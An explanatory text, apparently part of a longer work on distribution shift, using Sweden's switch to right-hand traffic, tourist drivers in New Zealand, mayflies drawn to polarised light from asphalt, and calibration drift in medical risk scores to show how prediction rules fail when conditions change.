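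People were also on their guard. In Popular Science, the transport-safety specialist Christina Rudin-Brown says that a Swede who turned into the wrong lane would at least meet drivers who thought it might happen. This caution is unlikely to have lasted. A later review of Swedish road-safety measures, *Effekter av vidtagna trafiksäkerhetsåtgärder under perioden 1968-1976*, found that some groups of road users knew the traffic rules less well than they had just after the changeover. Rudin-Brown adds that drivers who feel safer tend to go faster and take more risks. Traffic was also growing, and total deaths rose while deaths per 100,000 cars continued to fall.

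### Cars built for the other side

The switch to driving on the right also removed an old hazard. Nearly all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. When traffic kept left, this put drivers next to the kerb, where they had a poor view past the vehicle in front when overtaking. After the switch, they sat near the middle of the road and could see past it more easily.

Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, estimates how much this mismatch had raised accident risk. He used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries that stands in for the country being studied. Researchers normally choose the weights so that the mixture matches the country before a change, and then see how the two diverge afterwards. Roesel reversed the order. He matched on the years after 1967, when Sweden and the comparison countries all drove left-hand-drive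 cars on the right, and then compared them in the years before. Suppose Sweden and the mixture have the same accident risk after 1967, but in some earlier year Sweden's risk is 100 and the mixture's is 70. The mismatch would then account for the difference of 30.

Using this method, Roesel finds that right-hand traffic cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths in Sweden by about 30%, and that an earlier switch would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. He told Popular Science that the switch itself was a more likely cause of the drop than lower speeds or other safety measures.

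The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on the comparison countries. Sweden had almost as many road deaths in 1970 as in 1966. If driving on the right had cut deaths by 30% by then, Sweden would otherwise have had about 1,870 deaths in 1970 instead of 1,307. As part of the switch, the authorities also made lasting changes unrelated to where the driver sits. They rebuilt junctions, banned drivers from crossing certain solid lines, and announced stricter enforcement of the rule on who gives way. A comparison of Sweden before and after 1967 may attribute some of the effect of these changes to the driver's position. The new position also gave drivers a worse view of vehicles overtaking them, so the planners recommended an outside mirror on the left.

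Whatever the exact figure, the death toll is a poor measure of the harm done by old habits. Suppose a country expects 100 road deaths, but better visibility and slower driving prevent 30 of them, while people looking or steering the wrong way cause 12 new ones. The total falls to 82, the same percentage drop as in Sweden in 1967, even though old habits caused 12 deaths.

There is more direct evidence that the Swedes' habits persisted. In a survey for the official commission, the average driver admitted to at least one relapse into left-hand driving. Injury accidents involving bicycles and mopeds were above average for the first few weeks. To prepare for the change, researchers had photographed pedestrians and found that 70% looked right before leaving the kerb and only 15% looked left. The share who had looked left reached 80% only about 7 feet into the road. Looking right first suits left-hand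 traffic, where cars in the near lane come from the right, but in right-hand traffic a person who waits 7 feet to look left is already in the path of the nearest cars. Almost two months after the change, about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as under the old system. One Swedish psychologist predicted that the country would still have people liable to such mistakes until 2020.

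### Overseas drivers in New Zealand

Visitors to New Zealand, which drives on the left, have to adjust among local drivers who are not adjusting to anything. They can use a foreign licence for up to a year. NZTA's *Overseas licence crash statistics*, from the national transport agency, gives the factors that contributed to crashes in 2015–19 that killed or injured someone. A crash can have several:

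| Factor, among at-fault drivers | Overseas licence | New Zealand licence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost control | 28% | 23% |
| Failed to give way or stop | 26% | 20% |
| Did not see another party | 16% | 18% |
| Inattention or distraction | 16% | 19% |
| Failed to adjust to New Zealand rules or conditions | 28% | – |

Failure to adjust therefore played a part in just over a quarter of the crashes for which overseas drivers were at fault, and most of the other causes were as common, or nearly as common, among locals. The proportion was similar in 1995, when overseas drivers were at fault in 1.8% of all fatal and injury crashes and had failed to adjust in 0.5%, according to Figure.NZ's *Fatal and injury crashes that involve an overseas licence holder*. RNZ (2019) reports that failure to adjust was involved in five of 18 fatal crashes in 2017 in which a foreign driver was at fault.

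This category only roughly measures driving on the wrong side out of habit. Figure.NZ's (2017) definition also covers drivers who were unused to local conditions or didn't understand the give-way rules, which makes 28% too high. But police may record a driver who looks the wrong way at a junction and pulls out as having failed to give way or failed to see the other car, which would make 28% too low.

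Many overseas drivers also have no such habit to unlearn. Six countries account for just over half of the overseas drivers in these crashes. Three of them, Australia, India and the United Kingdom, drive on the left like New Zealand, and they supply 805 of the 1,801 drivers from the six. If that split held for all overseas drivers at fault, and only those used to driving on the right failed to adjust, about 51% of them would have failed to adjust. That is an upper limit for this split, because an Australian can misread a New Zealand road too. "A minority" is therefore a safer description of overseas drivers as a whole than of those who had to change sides.

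A report from Otago Regional Council also found that tourist crashes in the southern districts disproportionately involved unfamiliarity with New Zealand's rules or roads. This difference is to be expected, though, because police use the category for failing to adapt only for overseas drivers.

Among drivers in fatal crashes in 2015–19, 40% of those with overseas licences had failed to keep left, compared with 25% of New Zealanders. The gap suggests that foreign habits matter, but the overseas figure is based on only about 21 crashes a year, and it was 34% for 2014–18, which shares four of the same five years. New Zealanders also drift across the road when they are tired, distracted or overtaking carelessly. Because locals do most of the driving, they make up about 12 out of every 13 at-fault drivers who failed to keep left. Someone who sees a car on the wrong side of the road and assumes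 the driver is a tourist will usually be wrong.

Overseas drivers were involved in 18 of New Zealand's 292 road deaths in 2024 and about 100 of its 2,400 serious-injury crashes. Newstalk ZB's *Revealed* (2026) presents these figures as disproving a myth about foreign drivers. They show that foreigners cause few of the country's serious crashes, but not that foreigners drive safely. Showing that would require knowing how far visitors drive, and NZTA says nobody knows exactly.

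### A known change and an unnoticed one

The Swedish government knew the hour of the change and what the new rule would be, so it could slow traffic, post volunteers at crossings and warn people about each other's mistakes before anyone's reflexes had changed. These measures protected even those who still looked the wrong way.

Visitors usually know the local rule too, but they have to remember it without that help, and other drivers make no allowance for them. The man who hit Churchill was on the correct side of the road and had driven for eight or nine years without an accident. He had no reason to expect a pedestrian who was looking the other way. A reminder at the right moment might help more than another explanation of the rule. Stickers would be a cheap reminder, and the Otago Daily Times article *Coroner calls for ‘keep left’ stickers after tourist dies in wrong-lane crash* reports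 a proposal to use them.

Looking both ways takes a second and may prevent a collision, but a pedestrian who doesn't know that the convention has changed has no reason to do it and may take many crossings to discover the mistake. If the pedestrian looks only the wrong way, and a car is dangerously close on the other side at one crossing in fifty, the chance of twenty crossings in a row without such a car is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, and the habit will seem to have worked each time.

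A network trained on yearbook portraits up to 1970 labels a portrait from 1975 by the same rule as one from 1965, with no warning that the rule may be out of date. Its mistakes go unnoticed unless somebody checks them. Hairstyles changed gradually, and nobody announced what they changed to. Churchill only had to look the other way, but a user who suspected that fashions had changed would still need new portraits to find out how to correct the network's rule.

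## Mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt

Mayflies had no warning when people began to lay asphalt beside their streams, whereas Swedes knew in advance when their traffic rule would stop working. Mayflies grow up under water, and the winged adults live just long enough to mate and lay eggs, which also need water. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes females near Budapest that laid their eggs on a dry road year after year. Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, none of which survive on asphalt.

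The mistake comes from how mayflies recognise water. Light is a wave that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and direct sunlight vibrates in all such directions equally. A smooth, level surface reflects horizontal vibrations better than others, so light reflected from a pond is partly polarised, meaning that it vibrates more in one direction than in the rest. The degree of polarisation runs from 0% (no favoured direction) to 100% (only one). People barely notice the difference without special lenses, but many insects see it well. More than 300 species of aquatic insects fly towards horizontally polarised light when looking for water, according to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026).

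For a long time this was a good rule, because shallow water was the main natural source of strongly polarised light. The degree of polarisation was even a reliable sign of water that lasts all year, according to *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, which deals with worms that live inside mantids and make them jump into water, where the adult worms need to be. The natural asphalt seeps at Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles were an exception. They trapped water insects in the Ice Age, probably for the same reason that roads attract them now, but such places were presumably too rare to matter much.

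### Six surfaces on a Hungarian road

Mayflies lay eggs even on dry asphalt. Entomologists had usually assumed that mayflies use roads as landmarks to swarm over, or that wet roads shine like water, but neither idea explains this. In the early summers of 1996 and 1997, Kriska and colleagues laid one-by-two-metre sheets of six materials on a road within five metres of a mountain creek. They kept changing the order of the sheets and counted how many mayflies landed on a 10-centimetre square in 30 seconds.

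The table shows the results for *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, one of the two species they counted. No evening's count covers all six materials, so the last column, calculated for this report from their counts, compares each material with the black plastic on the same evenings.

| Surface | Degree of polarisation | Brightness (foil = 100) | Landings per 100 on black plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 23 | 100 |
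| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | 18 | 18 |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | 24 | 4 |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | 98 | 2 |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | 100 | 1 |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | 100 | fewer than 1 |

In the busiest half minute, 166 mayflies landed on the small square of black plastic. The foil and the cloths had few insects on them, and many of those were mating pairs that had dropped there by accident.

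Brightness can't explain why the mayflies preferred the black plastic, because the matt black cloth was about as dark. Smell and warmth can't explain it either, because the black and white plastics were the same material and all the sheets were equally warm. The swarm followed the black plastic when the researchers carried it level, but ignored it when they held it upright, which makes the reflected light vibrate vertically. Mayflies netted over the black plastic and released over another material flew back to the plastic. After swarming, the insects settled to rest on any of the sheets, so the preference seems to apply only to reproduction.

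One weakness is that glossy black plastic also reflects more light in the mirror direction than matt black cloth does, so gloss and polarisation varied together. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports a later experiment on the Danube that compared light sources instead of surfaces. In photographs showing about 150,000 mayflies, horizontally polarised light attracted 5 to 10 times as many as unpolarised light. In *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, smooth black plastic drew many mayflies of a third species, while a weakly polarising matt black surface with the texture of a rose petal drew practically none.

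### Stronger than the real thing

A road can give a stronger polarisation signal than a creek because asphalt absorbs the light that enters it and doesn't ripple. In a clear stream, some of the light that enters comes back out from the bottom. This light vibrates vertically, which partly cancels the horizontal polarisation of the reflection. Ripples tilt the surface and scatter the signal. Kriska and colleagues found that the road's polarisation was much more uniform than the creek's, and they call the road a supernormal stimulus, meaning an object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural target does.

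It is less certain how much more strongly asphalt polarises light than water does. In the comparison of surfaces, the dry road polarised light by about 31% and the wet road by 51%. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues give a range of 30% to 70% for natural water and 80% to 99% for many man-made objects. By those figures, a dry road polarises light about as much as natural water at the low end of the range, although the result depends a lot on the viewing angle, and this creek was rippled and mostly in shade. More importantly, Kriska and colleagues did not offer the mayflies a tray of water, so they showed that mayflies prefer strong polarisation to weak, but not that mayflies would choose asphalt over open water with both in view. The evidence for dragonflies is more direct. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) reports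 that they preferred crude oil to nearby water.

Where a new object gives a stronger signal than the real target, the rule makes its worst mistakes where its signal is strongest, and it can still look good on average. Suppose a valley has 1,000 patches, 100 of water and 900 of dry land. Five of the dry patches are tar seeps, and builders then pave another 95 with asphalt. Suppose also that tar and asphalt polarise light more strongly than any of the water, and everything else polarises it more weakly. The AUC falls only from 0.99 to 0.89, because polarisation still separates water from grass and soil. But an insect that sees water and road side by side, and flies to the stronger signal, will always pick the road.

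In general, a rule that picks out the highest-scoring cases is more vulnerable to new lookalikes than you would expect from its average performance, because a few lookalikes can take the top places.

### One road, two kinds of shift

Whether the new road is a concept shift or a covariate shift depends on which features the description includes, as it did with the yearbook portraits.

Suppose first that the only feature is whether a patch polarises light strongly or weakly. Before the paving, 105 patches in the valley gave a strong signal and 100 of them were water, so a patch with a strong signal had a 95% probability of being water. After the paving, 200 patches give a strong signal and the probability is 50%. This is a concept shift because the probability of water given a strong signal has changed, even though the share of water in the valley has stayed at 10%.

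Now add temperature. On the evenings when Kriska and colleagues worked, the creek was at 12 to 14 °C and the road was considerably warmer. In the valley, let all the water be cool and all the tar and asphalt warm:

| Observed features | Patches before | Patches after | Share that is water, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong polarisation, cool | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Strong polarisation, warm | 5 | 100 | 0% |
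| Weak polarisation | 895 | 800 | 0% |

The last column is the same before and after. Only the number of patches of each type has changed, so this is a covariate shift, even though the valley, the road and the insects are the same.

The first description applies to an insect that registers only whether polarisation is strong or weak. Half of that insect's strong signals will be false, but no better rule is available to it. The second shows that the surroundings still contain enough information to tell road from water, though mayflies may not be able to use it. They do respond to temperature, but the warm air over the road keeps them swarming there about 15 minutes longer than over the creek. Some water insects leave soon after landing on an unsuitable surface, but Kriska and colleagues saw no sign of this in the six species they watched.

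Other cases can be redescribed in the same way. Churchill's concept shift in New York becomes a covariate shift if the features include the country as well as the half of the road. The relation between features and traffic then stayed the same, and he had moved to a country that was rare in his experience. Adding the date as a feature turns any change into a covariate shift, but this doesn't help, because nobody has past cases with tomorrow's date on them. Calling a change a covariate shift is encouraging only if the rule was shaped by cases like those that are now common, and in the valley the only such cases were five tar seeps.

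### What counts as an ecological trap

Biologists call what happened to the mayflies an ecological trap. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines this as a poor choice of habitat based on cues that used to correlate with habitat quality. The paper treats it as one kind of evolutionary trap, a term that covers any decision an animal makes that goes wrong in this way. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, find the sea at night by the light of the open horizon, but lamps on beachfront buildings can lead them inland.

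A trap of this kind occurs only if the cue persists and still triggers the old response, the cue is no longer linked to fitness (survival and reproduction), and neither learning nor natural selection corrects the response in time. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population can die out if its numbers fall too low before it adapts.

Demonstrating a trap in the wild is difficult. Robertson and Hutto require evidence that the animals prefer the worse habitat or like it equally well, that fitness differs between the habitats, and that it is lower in the one they choose. They call it a severe trap if the animals prefer the worse habitat and an equal-preference trap if they don't distinguish. Of 45 papers that claimed to show a trap, or that other researchers cited as showing one, only eight had a reasonable measure of preference and only five met all three conditions. Many of the others relied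 on how densely animals lived in each habitat. Density is a poor guide to preference because dominant animals can force others out of the habitat they all prefer.

Robertson and Hutto rank the mayfly study among the three strongest and class the case as a severe trap. The mayflies certainly lose fitness, since every egg laid on the road dies, but the evidence that they prefer the road to water is weaker than Robertson and Hutto suggest. They define preference as choosing one option when others are available, and the experiment with sheets on the road didn't offer water. Kriska and colleagues saw mayflies swarm over the open stretches of the creek as well as over the road, and they didn't report what share of the females laid eggs in each place.

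*Empirical evidence for ecological traps* (2007) sets a stricter test. Animals must prefer a habitat where the population cannot sustain itself and avoid one where it can, and the paper concludes that no study had shown this. Asphalt is a clear example of the first kind of habitat, but the mayflies did not avoid the creek, so they fail the second half of the test. The two papers differ mainly in how they define a trap. The looser definition is enough to explain why a rule fails, but the stricter one is closer to what conservationists need to know to predict whether a species will decline. A later review, *Ecological traps* (2016), criticizes most research for looking at a few neighbouring patches of habitat instead of whole populations.

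### Can the insects adapt?

Adult mayflies have almost no opportunity to learn. Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge* describes adults that live for 24 to 48 hours and females that die as they release their eggs, so a female that lays her eggs on a road cannot learn from the mistake.

Natural selection could still eliminate the habit over generations, since females that lay on asphalt leave no offspring. But Robertson and Hutto point out that a trap that covers little ground compared with good habitat puts only slight pressure on the population as a whole. A road that attracts one female in a hundred does little harm, but the habit of laying eggs on it may last a long time for the same reason.

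Models give some idea of when traps become dangerous. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson, 2012) found that extinction is less likely when people add a new trap than when they spoil existing habitat, and that rapid evolution could save many populations. A road beside an intact creek is an added trap, the less dangerous kind. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) found that traps do most harm when they are very attractive, cut fitness severely and make up a large part of the available habitat. Asphalt fully meets the second condition and often meets the first.

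A short bridge may catch many more mayflies than its area suggests, because it can lie across their route. Mayfly larvae drift downstream, and females of some species fly back upstream before they lay. Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017), in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light*, describe how a bridge can divert these females, which then follow the road away from the water.

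There is little direct evidence of adaptation. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues looked for it in dragonflies and damselflies at four places in western Mexico, from a nature reserve with no cars to a town where satellite pictures showed 257. They expected insects in the town to have become warier of artificially polarised light. At each place they set out four metal trays, two that polarised light strongly and two weakly, and put water in one tray of each pair. The insects behaved much the same around the trays at all four places.

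This is weak evidence that the insects have not adapted. The researchers recorded only 136 insects at the trays, all but six of them male, so the experiment provides little evidence about where females lay eggs. None of the four most common species occurred at all four places, and only one species visited the trays in the town, so comparing the reserve with the town means comparing different species rather than the same species under different pressure. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues suggest that selection may be too weak to have had an effect, that it may already have removed the most easily fooled insects, or that dragonflies check other things before they settle, such as depth or smell. Their data fit all three explanations. They also cite a finding that moths from places with long-standing urban light pollution fly to light less than other moths do, so insects can apparently lose this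 kind of attraction.

Even a population that learned to ignore roads might not be safe for long, because people keep adding other kinds of surfaces. *Shedding light on biodiversity*, a review of how solar farms affect wildlife, lists solar panels among the newer objects on which insects may lay their eggs by mistake.

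## Medical risk scores that still rank patients but misstate their risk

A patient deciding whether to have heart surgery needs to know how dangerous it is. Doctors often estimate the danger with a risk score, a formula that turns facts about a patient into a probability, such as a 12% chance of dying. Such a score can keep ranking patients correctly for years after its percentages have become badly wrong.

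### From a patient's features to a percentage

Many risk scores are logistic regressions. The calculation starts with a weighted sum:

L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a feature of the patient, such as age in years, or 1 for an emergency operation and 0 for a planned one. The b in front of it is the feature's weight, which statisticians estimate from earlier patients. The first term, b₀, is the intercept, and it is the same for everyone. Because L can be any number, a second step squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

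p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

L is the logarithm of the odds, the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so adding a number to L multiplies the odds. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* gives the equation for EuroSCORE II, a score for deaths after heart surgery. The equation's intercept is about −5.32, which would give a risk of 0.5% if all the other terms were zero. An operation on the aorta inside the chest adds about 0.65 to L. This multiplies the odds by 1.9, raising a risk of 0.5% to 0.9% and a risk of 20% to 32%.

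The intercept therefore sets the overall level of predicted risk, and the weights determine how much that risk differs between patients. Lowering the intercept lowers every patient's predicted risk without changing their ranking.

The simplest check on a score is the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), the number of deaths divided by the sum of the stated probabilities. A ratio below 1 means the score overstates risk overall. In the chess club example, where the probabilities added up to four women but there were only two, the ratio is 0.5.

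A correct total can hide errors that cancel out, so statisticians also fit a second, very small logistic regression to the new patients, with the old L as its only feature:

new log odds = a + bL

Here a is the calibration intercept and b the calibration slope, and a perfectly calibrated score has a = 0 and b = 1. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* gives the usual interpretation. If the slope is near 1 but the intercept isn't 0, the overall level of risk has drifted but the relative weights still hold. If the slope is far from 1, the weights no longer fit. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a score that predicts a risk of nearly 100% for patients of whom 75% have the outcome, and nearly 0% for patients of whom 25% do. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough. Many statisticians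 estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1, so that the intercept measures only the overall level.

### A stated risk of 12% and a true risk of 6%

Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 heart patients and a score that was once perfectly calibrated. Care then improves so that the odds of dying fall by the same proportion for everyone, and a patient whose score says 12% now has a true risk of 6%:

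| Patients | Stated risk | Deaths expected | True risk now | Deaths now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 3% | 21 | 1.4% | 10 |
| 200 | 12% | 24 | 6% | 12 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 17% | 17 |
| All 1,000 | | 75 | | 39 |

The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) has fallen from 1 to 0.52. The middle group's odds fell from 12/88 to 6/94, a little under half their earlier value. The calibration intercept is the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old odds, −0.76, and the slope is still 1. The patients' ranking is unchanged, and the AUC is 0.75 before the improvement and 0.76 after it.

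A pure base-rate shift also moves every patient's log odds by the same amount, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. It leaves the AUC unchanged, as in the barracks. In the table, the same patients have become less likely to die. This is strictly a concept shift, and it is why the AUC changed slightly. When most risks are low, the two kinds of shift are almost impossible to tell apart.

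### Heart surgery in Britain

The original EuroSCORE (European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation) was based on data from 13,302 patients, collected in eight countries between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*. It came in two versions, a simple points total and a logistic regression.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, followed the logistic version through 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011:

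| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Operations that were coronary bypass only | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| Mean predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| O/E | 0.76 | 0.37 |

(Dividing the rounded averages gives 0.73 for the start, slightly less than the reported 0.76.) The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. The score already overstated risk in 2001, when it predicted about four deaths for every three that occurred. By 2011 it predicted nearly three for every one that occurred.

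The gap widened because predicted deaths rose while actual deaths fell. Predictions rose, as the score was designed to make them, because surgeons were operating on older patients and doing fewer simple bypasses. If the score had overstated risk only as much as it did in 2001, about 5.8% of patients in a group with a mean score of 7.6% would have died. The actual figure was 2.8%, so the risk for patients with a given score had roughly halved in ten years.

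The most obvious reason is better care. The score includes the patient's age but not the anaesthetist's skill or the quality of intensive care, so when those improve, a 75-year-old gets the same predicted risk as before but is more likely to survive. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a British study, reports that the hospital death rate among patients in their eighties halved to 4.4% over about 15 years, while their mean score stayed high. It attributes the fall to better anaesthesia and care around the operation, and adds that patients may have become fitter for their age. Hospitals could also have recorded illnesses more thoroughly, which would raise the predicted risk even if the patients themselves had not changed.

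A lower intercept would have corrected most of this error, though probably not all of it. In a later paper, *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) let the weights change over time. They found that poor function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pump) and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than a fixed model assigned them. Changes like these alter the ranking of patients, but they had barely affected the AUC.

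The error also distorts assessments of hospitals, because health services use such scores to judge whether a hospital's death rate is reasonable for the patients it treats. At the end of the period, a hospital with an average mix of patients and twice the national death rate would have a rate of 5.6%. The score would predict 7.6%, giving an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) of 0.74, so the hospital would appear to have prevented about a quarter of its expected deaths.

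EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of mortality risk prediction models* pooled tests of it on 190,378 patients and found that it performed respectably on average, with an AUC of 0.78 and an O/E of 1.12. But hospitals differed so much that the 95% prediction interval for O/E in a new setting ran from 0.43 to 2.91. A surgeon who adopts the score without checking it locally could overstate risk by a factor of two or understate it by a factor of nearly three.

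Two evaluations published in 2026 both found that it understated risk. In patients having bypass surgery at one centre, described in *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, EuroSCORE II predicted about 31 deaths and 44 occurred. The calibration slope was 1.008 and the intercept 0.385, much like the invented example with the sign reversed, although 44 deaths are few and the slope could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.66 to 1.35. In *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery*, which covers patients who had already had a heart operation, the AUC was 0.80 and O/E was 1.46. Neither result shows that the score has aged, because the patients also differ from those it was built on, and repeat operations are unusually dangerous. (A EuroSCORE 3 now exists, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment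 and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*.)

### A Massachusetts score in China

The Framingham heart study in Massachusetts produced a widely used risk score for coronary heart disease. The version discussed here was based on 5,215 white Americans aged 30 to 74, followed from 1971 to 1983. In 2004 Liu and colleagues tested it on 30,121 people aged 35 to 64 in 11 Chinese provinces, followed from 1992 to 2002. (*Comparison of the Framingham cohort and the Chinese multi-provincial cohort* compares the two groups.) The test therefore applied the score on another continent and to data collected about twenty years later.

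*Validity of the models predicting 10-year risk of cardiovascular diseases in Asia* reports that the Framingham model ranked Chinese participants moderately well, with an AUC of 0.705 for men and 0.742 for women. But the risks it predicted were much too high. According to *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea*, 8.0% of the Framingham men and 2.8% of the women had a heart attack or died of heart disease over ten years. The Chinese rates were about a fifth as high, at 1.5% for men and 0.6% for women.

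The Chinese participants had lower total cholesterol, which explains some of the difference in heart disease but little of the score's error, because the score already predicts a lower risk for people with lower cholesterol. The error arose mostly because Chinese and American men with the same age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking habits had different risks.

Liu and colleagues then recalibrated the score. It is a Cox regression, a relative of logistic regression that allows for how long researchers followed each person, and in outline it works like this:

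ten-year risk = 1 − S^h

S is the chance that a person with average risk factors stays free of heart disease for ten years, and h is the patient's hazard divided by the average hazard. Liu and colleagues kept the weights used to calculate h but replaced S and the average risk factors with Chinese values. As a rough illustration, we can treat each cohort's overall rate as the average man's risk, which makes S 0.92 for Framingham and 0.985 for China. A man with twice the average hazard then has a risk of 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, by the original score and 1 − 0.985², or about 3%, by the recalibrated one. Recalibration greatly improved the accuracy of the predicted risks.

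Studies disagree about how well this correction works across China. Chan, Wun and colleagues (2004), in *An appraisal of the calibrated Framingham equation for Chinese*, considered it for Hong Kong and judged its validity acceptable. But *Estimation of 10-year risk of fatal and nonfatal ischemic cardiovascular diseases* tested recalibrated Framingham models on another Chinese cohort, of 17,329 people, and found that they overstated heart-disease risk by about 97% in men (O/E about 0.51) and 228% in women (O/E about 0.30). Leung, Lin and colleagues, in *Framingham risk score for predicting cardiovascular disease in older adults*, also found that a recalibrated score overstated risk in older people in Hong Kong, though they lacked some laboratory measurements and had no data on new cases of disease. Chinese averages apparently don't describe every Chinese population, so a score with a corrected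 intercept can need correcting again elsewhere in China.

### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

Both of these scores use a fairly simple formula, which leaves open whether machine learning would hold up better. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) compared seven methods, on the same patients, for predicting acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) that began during a hospital stay. They built all seven models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them, unchanged, on each of the next nine years.

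Four of the methods were logistic regressions, one ordinary and three with different penalties that shrink the weights to reduce overfitting. The other three were naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class; a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees; and a neural network.

All seven models still ranked patients by risk as well as before, but they overestimated that risk. The overestimation grew each year in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network, whose predicted probabilities also remained accurate for more patients.

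Davis and colleagues also found that overprediction grew as kidney injury became rarer in the hospitals, and that the methods diverged when the links between the features and the outcome changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, calls the first change label shift (base-rate shift) and the second concept shift. The second label is well founded, because a pure base-rate shift would move the log odds of every well-calibrated model by the same amount, whatever its design, so it can't explain why some methods drifted much more than others. The first is less certain, because kidney injury also becomes rarer if doctors get better at preventing it in the same patients, and that changes the risk attached to given features.

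*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission, building the models on admissions from 2006 and testing them on those from 2007 to 2013. Here, a changing mix of patients contributed to the drift. In her thesis on both outcomes, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) reports that the random forest, the neural network and one of the penalised regressions were less vulnerable to this change in mix. A plausible reason is that an ordinary regression assumes that each feature adds to L in a straight line. If that is wrong for very old patients, for example, the error matters much more once they become common. A more flexible model may have learned the curve. But this can't fully explain the result, because a penalised regression also assumes straight lines.

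Other studies contradict this ranking of methods. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept slopes near 1 in later periods, while random forests and boosted trees (trees fitted one after another, each correcting the last) had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a 2026 study of thyroid cancer, a random forest moved to a second hospital had an AUC near 0.90 and an O/E of 0.61, but its slope was only 0.30, which means its predictions were far too extreme. Flexible models need a lot of data to get their probabilities right, and Davis and colleagues had the records of a national hospital system. Their result is good evidence about large models of that kind, but it gives little reason to expect that a random forest fitted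 in one clinic will stay well calibrated over time.

### Drift in systems that hospitals are using

Most of these studies applied a fixed score to old records. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems that a large healthcare organisation was using on patients, for 18 to 24 months each. Nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds in that time. The figures below are for the validation before launch, the first six months of use, and the months after that:

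| What the system predicts | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within a day | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Harm within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the calibration slope at first fell clearly while the AUC barely changed, as in the older pattern. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration generally worsens first, but the scan-based system's AUC fell 3 points in the first six months, when its slope was still statistically compatible with 1.

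These results also qualify the older studies in two ways. Ranking eventually got worse, and the scan-based system lost about a fifth of its lead over guessing. The slopes also fell well below 1, so lowering the intercept wouldn't be enough to repair these systems. Kopanitsa reports negative calibration intercepts too, down to −0.41 for sepsis, but their meaning depends on how they were calculated. If the slope was held at 1, a negative intercept means that the system overstates risk on average. If the intercept and slope come from the same fit, the intensive-care system's values of −0.36 and 0.71 would mean that it overstates risks above about 22% and understates lower ones.

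Changes in base rates can't explain much of the miscalibration, since the rate of transfer to intensive care, for example, stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Calibration was worst when more of the inputs were missing or late, and it was almost unrelated to patients' demographics. In the two acute-care systems, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. If a blood test value is missing, the sum L becomes a noisier measure of the patient's condition, which pulls the slope below 1. The model may therefore receive different data about patients who are just like earlier ones.

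These findings call for some caution because Kopanitsa is the only author, all four systems belong to one organisation, and the paper doesn't identify them. Missing data and miscalibration could also have increased together without one causing the other.

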